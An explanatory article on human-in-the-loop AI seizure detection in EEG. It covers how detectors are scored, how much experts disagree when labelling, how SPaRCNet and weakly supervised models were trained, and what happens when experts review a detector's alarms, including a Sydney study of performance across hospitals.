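# Human-in-the-loop AI for seizure detection: expert review and performance across hospitals

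## Brain recordings, seizure detectors and how they are scored

Automated seizure detection uses software to find epileptic seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, usually made with electrodes on the scalp. The software, called a detector, marks the stretches that look like seizures. Clinicians still read EEGs by eye as the standard of care, so in practice a detector works alongside people. Trained readers label the recordings it learns from, check what it marks, or use its output while they read EEGs and treat patients. Engineers call this design human-in-the-loop. How well it works depends on the software and the reader. It also depends on the hospital, because a detector that does well on one hospital's recordings may do badly on another's.

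### What an EEG shows

A seizure is a period of abnormal, synchronous activity in one or more populations of neurons. Most seizures last from a few seconds to two minutes and stop on their own. If one lasts longer than five minutes, or several occur without recovery between them, doctors call it status epilepticus and treat it as an emergency.

Scalp electrodes pick up the summed activity of many cells in the cortex as voltages of about 10 to 100 microvolts, roughly a tenth of what electrodes inside the skull would measure. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (Moutonnet, White and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement of some 20 electrodes at standard positions, sampled 256 to 512 times a second. Each line on the reader's screen shows the difference between two voltages, and the montage determines which two.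 A bipolar montage subtracts the voltages of neighbouring electrodes, while a referential montage subtracts a common reference from every electrode, such as the signal at the ear or the average of all electrodes.

A seizure typically appears in these lines as a rhythm that begins, builds up and changes. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* (Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal, 2024) sets out the formal definition for critically ill patients. Either sharp discharges repeat faster than 2.5 times a second for at least 10 seconds, or a pattern of any speed lasts at least 10 seconds and definitely evolves. Evolution means that the frequency, shape or location of the waves clearly changes at least twice in a row in the same direction. Plenty of abnormal EEG activity falls just short of this definition. Many people with epilepsy have isolated sharp discharges between seizures, and injured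 brains produce slow periodic discharges that experts do not all classify the same way. Recordings also contain artefacts. A blink can produce hundreds of microvolts, and chewing, heartbeat and breathing leave rhythmic traces.

Some seizures have no outward sign and can be detected only on EEG. A patient in intensive care who is having nonconvulsive seizures may just seem drowsy or confused, as a patient with infection or liver failure would. Seizures in newborns are even harder to recognise without EEG. *Technical standards for recording and interpretation of neonatal electroencephalogram in clinical practice* cites a study of 51 term babies with disturbed brain function, in which 34% of the seizures on EEG had signs visible on video, and staff recognised the signs in only 9% of all the seizures on EEG.

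A seizure can also be visible in the patient's behaviour but not in the EEG. A seizure deep in the temporal lobe may not reach the scalp electrodes, and muscle activity during a convulsion can hide the brain's signal. Clinicians then have to rely on video of the patient for the diagnosis. Video and EEG together also help them identify non-epileptic attacks, which resemble seizures but lack the abnormal brain activity. Software that receives only the EEG cannot find a seizure that left no trace there, and whether that counts as a miss depends on whether the experts who labelled the recording had the video. Moutonnet and colleagues add that a detector trained on convulsions may learn to recognise the muscle artefact instead of the seizure.

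### Three places where hospitals record

In an epilepsy monitoring unit, patients stay for days under continuous video and EEG so that staff can record their habitual seizures, often with surgery in mind. According to *Seminars in epileptology*, the recommended array has 25 electrodes, which adds a lower row over the temporal lobes to the standard set. Staff watch around the clock and test the patient's responses during a seizure. In the unit described in *Effects of Antiepileptic Drug Tapering on Episodic Memory*, technicians also review each 24-hour recording afterwards and mark suspicious segments for a neurologist. In a survey of 341 US centre directors, cited in *Challenges and Prospects in Epilepsy Monitoring Units*, 68% reported one EEG technologist to four beds during working hours. Seizures are rare even in these units. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *SzCORE as a benchmark*,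 used recordings from 65 patients in a Danish unit, all of whom had at least one seizure during their stay. The recordings contained 398 seizures in 4,360 hours, about one every 11 hours.

Seizure detection is more urgent in adult intensive care, where doctors need to know whether an unresponsive patient is having seizures now. Most seizures there are nonconvulsive. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* reports pooled data on more than 20,000 critically ill adults with suspected seizures, 17.9% of whom had nonconvulsive seizures on continuous EEG. According to the estimate Bitar and colleagues give, 24 hours of recording identifies 88% of patients with nonconvulsive seizures, and 48 hours identifies 93%.

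Someone must then read those hours of recording. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026), a technologist spends up to two hours on each 24-hour recording, and a physician needs about 15 minutes to finish the report. Staff typically review the recordings in blocks, every one to two hours, so a seizure that starts just after one review can go unseen until the next. The clinic is developing a detector with a company, so it has a stake in showing manual reading as slow. Reading speed also varies. In *Outpatient long-term video EEG as new diagnostic approach in Germany*, a study of only five patients recorded at home, experts needed an average of 2.9 hours to read 4.6 days of recording. But the longest delays come before anyone reads an EEG. Bitar and colleagues cite a series of 23 emergency patients with nonconvulsive status epilepticus,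 10 of whom were diagnosed more than 24 hours after admission.

The benefit of earlier detection is less clear. A Swiss trial randomised 364 critically ill adults to continuous EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures, but mortality at six months was similar in both groups.

Neonatal intensive care is just as urgent, and fewer people there can read an EEG. Rennie, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Characterisation of neonatal seizures and their treatment using continuous EEG monitoring*, followed 214 newborns in six European units. Each baby wore about nine electrodes. Doctors relied mainly on amplitude-integrated EEG, a compressed display that shows hours of recording from a channel or two at a glance, and called on a neurophysiologist when one was available. Experts who later read every recording in full found seizures in 75 babies, with a median of 24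 seizures each. Fourteen of the 75 had received no antiseizure drug during monitoring, while 27 babies without any seizure on EEG had received one. When doctors did give a drug, only 11% of doses came within an hour of the start of the seizure episode. Rennie and colleagues chose one hour as a reasonable time to act on a recognised seizure, but no guideline sets that limit.

### How a detector works

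Detectors differ in the model at their centre, but most of them process a recording in the same order.

The first step is to filter the recording. A band-pass filter keeps frequencies between roughly 0.5 and 40 Hz, which removes slow drift and much of the muscle noise, and a notch filter removes mains interference at 50 or 60 Hz. There is no standard choice of filters, and filtering too aggressively will also remove part of the seizure signal.

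The software then cuts the recording into windows. In the 30 submissions to Dan and colleagues' 2025 open challenge, windows lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes and usually overlapped. A model gives each window a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles a seizure. Some models use features that engineers chose, such as the strength of particular frequencies. Others, including 17 of the 30 submissions, are deep neural networks that learn their own features from the filtered signal or its frequency content.

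The detector then compares each window's score with a threshold. Suppose six successive 10-second windows, without overlap, score 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the second, third and fifth windows pass. A merging rule fills the short gap, and the detector reports one 40-second event. With a threshold of 0.85, only the third window passes, and a rule against very short events may discard it, leaving no seizure in the output. Smoothing the scores with a moving average also changes the result. These steps determine which events a nurse or neurologist sees, and a hospital can change some of them without retraining the model.

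### Scoring the output

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its marks with a reference standard, the annotations of one or more experts. The comparison gives three counts: true positives (TP, seizures found), false negatives (FN, seizures missed) and false positives (FP, marks where the experts saw no seizure). Evaluators calculate the common measures from these counts.

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of reference seizures that the detector found.
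- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that correspond to a reference seizure.
- F1 score = 2 × sensitivity × precision / (sensitivity + precision), the harmonic mean of the two. It is low whenever either of them is low.
- False alarm rate = the number of false alarms per 24 hours of recording.

These formulas can count either windows or whole seizures, and the choice makes a great difference. In an invented one-hour recording, cut into 360 windows of 10 seconds, an expert has marked two seizures, one from 10:00 to 12:00 (12 windows) and one from 40:00 to 40:30 (3 windows). Detector A marks 10:30 to 11:00, inside the first seizure; 25:00 to 25:10, when there was no seizure; and 40:40 to 41:00, just after the second seizure. Detector B marks the first seizure exactly and nothing else.

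Scored by window, A has three correct marks, three false marks and twelve missed seizure windows. Scored by event, with some tolerance for late marks, it has found both seizures and raised one false alarm.

| Detector and method | TP | FN | FP | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, by window | 3 | 12 | 3 | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| A, by event | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
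| B, by window | 12 | 3 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| B, by event | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

B scores higher by window and A scores higher by event. A neurologist who wants to know how many seizures the patient had would prefer A, even though it raised one false alarm in the hour, a rate of 24 a day. Someone who needs the total time spent in seizure would prefer B.

Real detectors show gaps of the same kind. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, proposed a common scoring framework and tried it on several existing models. On a public set of recordings from a Boston children's hospital, one of them reached an F1 score of 53.9% by event and 21.7% by one-second sample. (Evaluators commonly average such scores over patients, so a published F1 need not equal the harmonic mean of the published sensitivity and precision.)

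The event rules in SzCORE are now a usual choice, and the 2025 challenge, in which the best F1 score was 43%, used them unchanged:

- Any overlap between an alarm and a reference seizure counts as a detection, however short.
- An alarm still counts if it falls within 30 seconds before the seizure's start or 60 seconds after its end.
- Events less than 90 seconds apart merge into one.
- Events longer than five minutes split into pieces of at most five minutes.

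The tolerances exist because even experts find it hard to place the start and end of a seizure. Without the splitting rule, a detector that marked an entire hour would be credited with finding every seizure in it while raising only one alarm. Dan and colleagues call the chosen values "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic", and the values suit some uses better than others. Detector A's last mark came 10 seconds after the seizure ended, which is soon enough for someone who will review the recording in the morning but too late to bring a nurse to the bedside during the seizure. Merging can also make the count much too low for a newborn with many brief seizures in close succession.

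Older papers often report accuracy or specificity (the share of non-seizure windows that the detector left unmarked). SzCORE avoids both because a detector can score well on them without finding any seizures. In the invented hour, Detector A classifies 345 of the 360 windows correctly, an accuracy of 96%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have the same accuracy.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-seizure windows falsely marked, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random seizure window scores above a random non-seizure window, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing models before choosing a threshold, but it does not account for how rare seizures are. A day has 8,640 ten-second windows. If a detector falsely marks 1% of them, which looks excellent on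 the curve, it produces about 86 false windows a day before any merging.

Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how often the patient has seizures as well as on the detector. If a detector raises two false alarms a day, its precision is 67% for a patient with four detected seizures a day and zero for a patient with none. The false alarm rate is the same for both patients, and it is a better guide than precision to how often the software will interrupt somebody.

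### Where the expert comes in

A person can enter this process at three points, and each affects a different part of the score. The first is labelling, where experts mark the seizures in the recordings that train the model. Similar expert annotations serve as the reference standard for testing it. If the experts mark too little or too much, the detector learns the error, and a test against the same experts' labels may not reveal it.

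An expert can review each of the detector's alarms and accept or reject it. In the invented hour, a competent reader would reject A's alarm at 25:00, raising its precision by event to 100%. The reader would not find the seizure B missed, because B raised no alarm for it. Reviewing alarms can therefore remove false ones, but it cannot raise sensitivity above the detector's own unless the reader also looks at the rest of the recording.

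Finally, a clinician can read the whole EEG, or treat the patient, with the detector's output in view. A clinician who reads the whole EEG can still catch the seizure that B missed. But the detector's marks may influence the clinician's judgement. They may pay less attention to an unmarked stretch than they would have without the marks, or give the patient an unnecessary drug because of a confident false alarm.

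## How experts label recordings, and where they disagree

The cheapest way to label a recording is to have one expert mark every seizure in it. The marks then follow one person's standards throughout, but they don't show which ones another expert would dispute. Studies that use several experts need a rule for combining their opinions into one label.

Researchers commonly settle labels by majority vote. In *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, an evaluation of a commercial detector, at least two neurologists read each recording without knowing the patient's history. If they disagreed, the researchers added readers until one answer had a majority. Other groups settle disagreements by discussion. In *Outcomes of patients with altered level of consciousness and abnormal electroencephalogram*, two neurophysiologists read each EEG separately, then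 met with a third to discuss any disagreements. Discussion can catch a simple oversight, such as an artefact that one reader missed. But the most senior person may sway the others, and the final label does not show whether anyone objected. Voting preserves more information if the counts are recorded, because they distinguish a segment that all ten experts call a seizure from one that splits them six to four.

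Researchers can also let experts answer that they are unsure. In *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures*, three experts labelled 1,000 recordings from implanted electrodes, marking each channel as seizure, non-seizure or unsure.

### How often experts agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two readers give the same label. It flatters them when seizures are rare, because two people who hardly ever call a seizure will agree on most segments whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

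κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the two would reach if each kept their own rate of calling seizures but handed out the labels at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose readers A and B each label the same 100 segments:

| | B: seizure | B: no seizure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: seizure | 15 | 5 | 20 |
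| A: no seizure | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

In an example with 100 segments, one expert labels 20 as "seizure", another labels 25, and they agree on 85 segments. By chance, both would say "seizure" 5% of the time (0.20 × 0.25) and "no seizure" 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75), so chance agreement is 65%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57.

If each reader instead calls only three seizures in the 100 segments, with just one in common, they agree on 96 segments. But chance agreement is 94%, so kappa drops to 0.31. Some researchers think kappa is too low when events are rare and use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.96 for these labels. An agreement figure therefore means little without knowing which statistic was used and how common the seizures were.

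Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, measured agreement among 30 experts from 18 institutions. The experts labelled 50,697 ten-second segments of EEG, all recorded at Massachusetts General Hospital. They chose from six categories: seizure, four patterns that resemble seizures and are common in critically ill patients, and "other". The four patterns are the lateralised (mainly on one side of the head) and generalised (on both sides) forms of periodic discharges and rhythmic delta activity. Periodic discharges are sharp waves that recur at nearly regular intervals, while rhythmic delta activity consists of slow waves with no gap between them.

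Two experts gave the same segment the same label 52% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. An individual expert agreed with the majority 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

*Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper from the same group, broke the results down by pattern. The average expert recognised 52% of the segments that the majority of the other experts called seizures, with individual experts ranging from 23% to 87%. Average precision was only 17%, so when an expert called a segment a seizure, the majority usually called it something else. Precision was low largely because seizures were rare, making up 1.5% of the test segments. In 1,000 such segments there would be about 15 seizures, and a reader with average sensitivity and the average false positive rate of 7% would correctly mark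 eight of them and wrongly mark 69 other segments as seizures.

The experts seemed about equally able to tell seizures from other activity, but they had different thresholds for calling something a seizure. When the researchers plotted each expert's sensitivity against their false positive rate, a single receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve accounted for about 95% of the variation. The fit was looser for precision against sensitivity, at 75%, so different thresholds probably do not explain all of the disagreement.

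Other studies report far better agreement, mostly because their readers had an easier task. Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, found 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus across 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes each. Their readers judged whole recordings, which would make high agreement easy if most contained no seizure. Patient selection also affects agreement, which was very high in two small groups of patients with known brain abnormalities. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, two readers classified the seizure patterns in 64 recordings from 16 patients with a kappa of 1. In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, readers of 34 records agreed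 on the number of seizures with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on counts, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96. Intensive care recordings contain many more borderline patterns, and Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, cite a kappa of only 0.34 for seizures in large datasets.

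### SPaRCNet

Jing and colleagues collected their labels to train SPaRCNet, a model that sorts ten-second segments into the same six categories. The recordings came from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and had a median length of 18 hours. In total, 124 people labelled segments, but many labelled only a few or lacked specialist training. The researchers compared the model with 20 who had completed a fellowship in clinical neurophysiology and had each labelled at least 1,000 segments.

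The supplement, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023), explains how the team applied the experts' labels to more segments. Only 9,129 segments had labels from at least ten of the 20 experts, the number that earlier work suggested a stable consensus requires. An algorithm divided each recording into stretches of steady signal power. Experts had labelled the segment at the centre of a stretch, and the team gave the same label to every other segment in it. This expanded the 9,129 segments to 71,982, which the team split about equally between training and testing, with no patient in both sets. The same procedure produced another 111,095 training segments with labels from at least three people.

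Training then went through four stages:

1. The team trained a first network on the well-labelled training segments.
2. They used it to place all the training segments on a two-dimensional map, with similar segments close together.
3. Each expert had left many segments unlabelled. The team filled each gap by copying that expert's label from the nearest segment on the map that the expert had labelled. They then added up the real and copied votes for each segment and converted them to fractions.
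4. They trained a second network on the less well-labelled segments, using both the direct labels and these fractions, and finished by training it again on the well-labelled ones.

Training on the fractions of votes lets the model learn how divided the experts were, as well as which category they favoured. If 12 of 20 votes are for seizure and eight are for lateralised periodic discharges, the target is 0.6 and 0.4. The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the fraction of votes for a category and q is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is zero when the two match. If the model gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in this example, the penalty would be 0.31 because the probability for seizure is too high.

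The map in the second stage reflects the first network's measure of similarity, so copying labels passes any mistake in that measure into the labels for the next network. Well-labelled seizures were also scarce, with 545 segments for training and 549 for testing. Their labels came from a smaller number of separate expert judgements, because one judgement could cover a whole stretch. Most of SPaRCNet's training seizures, 20,866 segments, came from the less well-labelled set.

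The researchers compared the model with each of the 20 experts, taking the majority label of the other 19 as the truth. They plotted the expert's sensitivity and false positive rate as a point and checked whether the model's ROC curve passed above it. They did the same with precision and sensitivity. The table gives the share of experts whose point fell below the model's curve.

| Pattern | Average expert's sensitivity (range) | Experts below the model's ROC curve | Experts below its precision–sensitivity curve |
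|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 52% (23–87%) | 45% | 50% |
| Lateralised periodic discharges | 68% (36–91%) | 20% | 35% |
| Generalised periodic discharges | 67% (25–93%) | 50% | 50% |
| Lateralised rhythmic delta activity | 54% (25–81%) | 75% | 90% |
| Generalised rhythmic delta activity | 61% (25–90%) | 55% | 70% |
| Other | 50% (5–90%) | 40% | 45% |

For seizures, SPaRCNet ranked in the middle of the group, with 11 of the 20 experts performing better than its ROC curve. *Computer Program Identified Seizures with Expert-Accuracy, Researchers Demonstrate* (2023), a news release from BIDMC, the Boston hospital where the corresponding author works, includes a stronger claim. In it, he said that the program identified seizures and similar patterns "at least as well as" neurologists with subspecialty training. The paper's statistical test was lenient enough to allow that claim. It counted the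 model as "noninferior" if the confidence interval for the share of experts the model outperformed stayed above 20%, so a model could pass even if most experts beat it. For lateralised periodic discharges, the interval began at exactly 20%, and the paper still counted the result as noninferior.

The comparison also favored the model, because each expert had only one operating point, while the model could be compared with each expert at whichever threshold gave it the best result. A hospital has to choose one threshold and use it for all patients.

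SPaRCNet was better calibrated for seizures than 95% of the experts. If 30% of experts would call a certain kind of segment a seizure, a well-calibrated reader calls about 30% of such segments seizures. Good calibration is a strength because experts differ mainly in their thresholds, but it shows that the model reproduces the spread of expert opinion, not that it is right about whether a patient is having a seizure.

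Because the test used separate segments, the researchers could not report false alarms per hour or how soon the model would detect a seizure. Measuring either requires continuous recordings that several experts have labelled from beginning to end.

### Training on notes that staff already write

Few hospitals could repeat that labelling effort, but most already have notes that can serve as labels. Technicians and trainees type these notes into a recording as they go through it, to help the physician who reads it later. Training a model on such plentiful but unreliable labels is called weak supervision.

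Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, tried weak supervision with 12 years of notes from Stanford's adult and children's hospitals, covering about 136,000 recordings from about 12,400 patients. They estimated that labelling the same recordings by hand would take more than 25,000 hours and cost over $3 million.

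The technicians' notes were poor labels. An epilepsy specialist marked every seizure in 112 of the recordings for comparison. Only 37% of the seizure notes matched a seizure he had marked, and the notes covered only 45% of the seizures. The hospital had told the technicians to mark anything suspicious, and when a patient had many seizures they usually marked only a few. Some notes also relied on the video, so the EEG at that moment might show nothing.

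Networks trained on these notes nevertheless did well. The researchers took 25,386 clips from children and 32,596 from adults, half of them with a seizure note, and trained a separate model for each group. With 60-second clips, the AUROC was 0.93 for children and 0.94 for adults. With 12-second clips, it was 0.91 for children and 0.82 for adults. The researchers suggest that adult seizures more often develop slowly, which makes them harder to recognise in a short clip.

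The same network did much worse when trained on about 240 expert-labelled clips per group. Its F1 score on 60-second clips was 0.60 for children and 0.41 for adults, against 0.77 and 0.76 when trained with the notes. Persyst 13, a widely used commercial detector, scored 0.61 and 0.65. The notes supplied more than 100 times as many clips, so the result shows that quantity can make up for a lot of noise, but not that a technician's note is as useful as an expert's label. The scores would be lower on a ward, where seizures are much rarer than in the test. The children's test set had 52 seizures in about 250 clips. One specialist, who had also checked the notes, supplied all the test labels.

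Three years later, the group also used the rest of the staff's notes. *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, a preprint by Saab, Tang and colleagues (2023), used 68,920 hours of Stanford EEG, cut into more than four million one-minute clips. Two specialists labelled 626 hours from 395 patients. The researchers used half of those hours to train a comparison model and kept the other half for testing. Training on expert labels alone (16,058 clips, 408 with a seizure onset) gave an AUROC of 0.733. Training with the notes (about 4.1 million clips and 25,254 onsets) raised it to 0.856.

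The model did worse than that average on some groups of recordings. The AUROC was 0.894 for adults but 0.829 for patients of the children's hospital. The model also falsely marked as seizures 27% of the clips that contained some other abnormality, compared with 8% of clips overall. Saab and colleagues suspected that the labels were the cause. A model that learns only "seizure" and "not seizure" has to put normal sleep, a chewing artefact and a run of sharp discharges into the same class, so it gets little practice at telling seizures from the patterns that resemble them, which trainee readers learn by name.

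Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,000 most common phrases in the notes and settled on 26 kinds of event, including seizures, spikes, slowing and movement. They wrote simple text-matching rules to find each kind, so that "sz" and "spasm" both counted as seizure, and then trained the same network to recognise all 26.

| Test group | AUROC, seizure labels only | AUROC, all 26 labels |
|---|---|---|
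| All patients | 0.856 | 0.915 |
| Adults | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Adults in intensive care | 0.885 | 0.940 |
| Patients of the children's hospital | 0.829 | 0.912 |
| Focal spike-and-wave seizures | 0.843 | 0.920 |
| Seizures with evolving rhythmic slowing | 0.898 | 0.932 |
| Generalised spike-and-wave seizures | 0.855 | 0.900 |

The gap between adults and children shrank from 6.5 points to 1.5. Gains for the last two seizure types in the table could be due to chance. The overall false positive rate fell from 8% to 2%, and false positives per 24 hours fell by about half at every sensitivity the researchers tried. This large improvement required no extra labelling, but a 2% rate still means about 29 falsely marked one-minute clips a day.

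The approach also depends on how local staff write their notes. Stanford's staff used "x" or "xx" for an abnormality they could not identify, and text-matching rules built around such shorthand may fail at other hospitals. All the notes and test patients came from the same two hospitals.

### Letting the model guide the labelling

Active learning is meant to save expert time by asking for fewer, better-chosen labels. Developers train a model on a small labelled set and run it on a large unlabelled one. They then ask experts to label the segments the model is least certain about, add those labels to the training set and train again. If the model gives three segments seizure scores of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.03, the expert labels the one at 0.55, because labels for the other two would probably only confirm the model's predictions.

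EEG poses a particular problem for active learning. When Jing and colleagues mapped SPaRCNet's output, segments with a clear pattern lay at the tips of a starfish shape and ambiguous ones lay near its centre. Towards the centre, the model's uncertainty rose and the experts' labels became more haphazard. An active learning system that selects the most uncertain segments for labelling would therefore tend to send experts the ones on which they disagree. With one reader, the labels would mostly reflect that person's threshold for identifying a pattern. Having several readers label each segment would make the labels more reliable, but would lose some of the saving in labelling work.

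Jing and colleagues tried a time-saving method related to active learning, though they did not test active learning itself. They had SPaRCNet sort each of 15 recordings, most of them 12 to 13 hours long, into 50 clusters of similar segments. One expert then reviewed the clusters, accepting or replacing the model's label for each. The review took an average of 2.1 minutes per 12 hours of EEG. A hospital could label its whole archive at that speed, but the researchers measured only the time and did not check the accepted labels against a full reading. A brief seizure inside a cluster labeled as something else could easily be missed.

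### What "expert-level" means

A model can outperform individual experts even when experts define the right answer, because the majority is more consistent than its members. The SPaRCNet supplement gives a small example in which three raters label five cases and the majority decides each one. Two of the raters match the majority in four cases and the third matches it in two, so they score 80%, 80% and 40%. An algorithm that has learned to predict the majority scores 100%, without any better knowledge of the patients than the raters have.

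The score therefore depends on who is in the group. Alsherbini and colleagues tested how much, using 604 recordings from Ceribell's portable ten-electrode headband. Five experts judged whether each recording showed status epilepticus on the EEG, and two more did the same for 382 of them, all without clinical information. The study also tested Ceribell's algorithm, Clarity, and company staff were among the authors, but the results for the human readers are interesting regardless of one's view of the product.

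A majority of the whole group found status epilepticus in eight recordings. Measured against that majority, the most cautious reader had a sensitivity of 12.5% and a specificity of 100%, while the reader most inclined to diagnose it had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 86%. These look like the differences in threshold that Jing and colleagues described. Removing the most cautious reader left the majority's count at eight, but removing the reader most inclined to diagnose it reduced the count to three.

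Many studies use a panel of three readers, and five readers can form ten such panels. In the same 604 recordings, these panels identified between 4 and 18 cases of status epilepticus, depending on who was included. Clarity found seven of the eight cases defined by the full group of five, a sensitivity of 87.5%. The same output had a median sensitivity of 71.4% when measured against the panels of three.

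The algorithm's median sensitivity was still higher than that of the readers outside each panel, which was 50%, but its specificity was lower, at 93.9% against 98.4%. It could fairly be called better or worse than the experts, depending on the measure. The difference in specificity matters a great deal because there were so few cases. Of the 582 recordings on which at least 80% of the readers agreed, two showed status epilepticus. Clarity flagged both, along with 28 recordings that did not show it.

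Disagreement among experts affects both the training and the testing of a model. Svantesson, Eklund and Thordstein make this point about the brief discharges that occur between seizures, in *Interrater agreement of annotations of epileptiform discharges*. If experts differ, a model trained on their marks will perform worse, and the marks used to test it will be just as variable. Experts at one hospital can also share a habit, such as labeling fast periodic discharges as seizures. A model trained and tested on their labels would still score well, but a hospital with a stricter convention would count those detections as false alarms.

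SPaRCNet's labels came from many institutions, which gives some protection against any one hospital's habits, though its recordings came from only one. The Brain Data Science Platform licenses these labels to other developers as *SPaRCNet data*, and models trained on them may learn the same group's thresholds. Saab and colleagues took their notes, recordings and test labels all from Stanford.

Testing a system against outside experts makes it easier to detect labeling habits it has picked up from its annotator. To test *GROND*, a system that measures periodic and rhythmic patterns, four experts independently scored 200 segments of each pattern. One was the main annotator of the project's data, and the other three had not helped develop the system. If a system's results match its own annotator's scores much more closely than the outsiders' scores, it has probably learned that annotator's habits.

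## Experts who check a detector's alarms

Alarm review is the quickest way to use a working detector. An expert checks only the alarms and does not read the rest of the recording. This suits recordings that run for days and contain few seizures. *RAMSES* (2020) presents such a system for intensive care as a way to relieve staff of manual reading "while retaining the vast majority of seizures". The share of seizures retained depends on the reviewer as well as the software.

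### What review can change

A seizure gets into the final count only if the detector marks it and the reviewer accepts the mark. The sensitivity of the two together is therefore a product:

joint sensitivity = chance that the detector marks a seizure × chance that the reviewer accepts a marked seizure

Suppose a group of patients has 100 seizures, the detector marks 80 of them, and the reviewer accepts 90% of those. The hospital then finds 72 seizures, and even a perfect reviewer would raise that only to 80. To find 90% of seizures with a reviewer who accepts 95% of the real ones the detector marks, a hospital needs a detector with a sensitivity of about 95% (0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947).

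Expert review is much better at removing false alarms than at catching missed seizures. If a detector raises 50 false alarms a day and the reviewer wrongly accepts 2% of them, one a day remains. Developers who expect a human check can therefore set a low threshold and tolerate many false alarms, though the reviewer must spend time checking them. The reviewer may also occasionally notice an unmarked seizure near an alarm on the same screen.

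A hospital cannot use a study of ordinary EEG reading to estimate what share of a detector's correct alarms a reviewer will accept. People and software both find long, strongly rhythmic seizures easier, so a reviewer may accept nearly every real seizure the detector marks and still miss many when reading unaided. The acceptance rate can also be low. In *The Power of ECG in Semi-Automated Seizure Detection*, a neurologist and a data expert checked a detector's marks on two channels of EEG recorded behind the ear. The detector had found 196 of 221 seizures (89%), with about 43 false detections per 24 hours, but the readers reached a sensitivity of only 59.1%, or 62.2% when they could also see the heart signal. The files they checked seem to have included the seizures that the detector missed. If so, they accepted about 59% of the real seizures they were shown when using the EEG alone. If not,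 they accepted about 67%. These readers had an unusually hard task, because two channels provide far less information than the usual 20 electrodes.

Each additional person who can reject an alarm can lower the combined sensitivity, which is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of real seizures each reviewer accepts. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a trial protocol for EEG recorded under the skin, has technicians remove suspected false positives before the treating clinician sees the rest. The detector's mean sensitivity in earlier data was 89%. If technicians and clinicians each accepted 95% of the real seizures they saw, the combined sensitivity would fall to 80%.

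### The Sydney study

Yang, Truong and colleagues (2021), in *Continental generalization of an AI system for clinical seizure recognition*, tested expert review of a detector's alarms at Royal Prince Alfred Hospital in Sydney. The model was trained only on recordings from the public collection of Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. These covered 752 hours and 2,370 seizures from 592 patients. Seizures took up 6.2% of those hours, compared with 0.2% of the recording time in Sydney. The two hospitals also used EEG equipment from different manufacturers.

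The detector works in two stages. It cuts the EEG into 12-second segments, removes the parts of the signal that track eye movements, and passes the frequency content to a neural network. Any segment with a seizure probability of 10% or more, a deliberately low threshold, goes on to the second stage. This stage measures how strong and how regular the rhythms are in five frequency bands and compares them with the same patient's previous two hours. It raises an alarm only if the values exceed the 85th percentile of those two hours in every band. The comparison adapts the detector to each patient without retraining. It could also make seizures harder to detect in someone who has them almost continuously, because earlier seizures would raise the threshold for the next one.

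Yang and colleagues ran the model unchanged on 14,590 hours of recordings made from 192 adults between 2011 and 2019, and compared its alarms with hospital staff's annotations from those years. The model's AUROC was 0.84 on Temple patients outside the training set and 0.82 in Sydney. The drop is small, but the paper reports no event sensitivity or false alarm rate for Temple, so the two hospitals can be compared only on AUROC.

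Without a reviewer, the detector found 76.68% of the Sydney seizures and raised about 56 false alarms per 24 hours, some 34,000 in all. The REAL-ASE protocol quotes a median of 0.3 false detections an hour for detectors that use many channels, or about seven a day, so the Sydney detector raised roughly eight times as many. Its performance also varied from year to year. Sensitivity was 84% in 2012 and 58% in 2018, and AUROC ranged from 0.91 in 2012 to 0.68 in 2017. The model stayed the same, so the variation must have come from the patients, the recordings or the annotations. Each year had only 11 to 28 patients, so a few difficult ones could have caused much of it.

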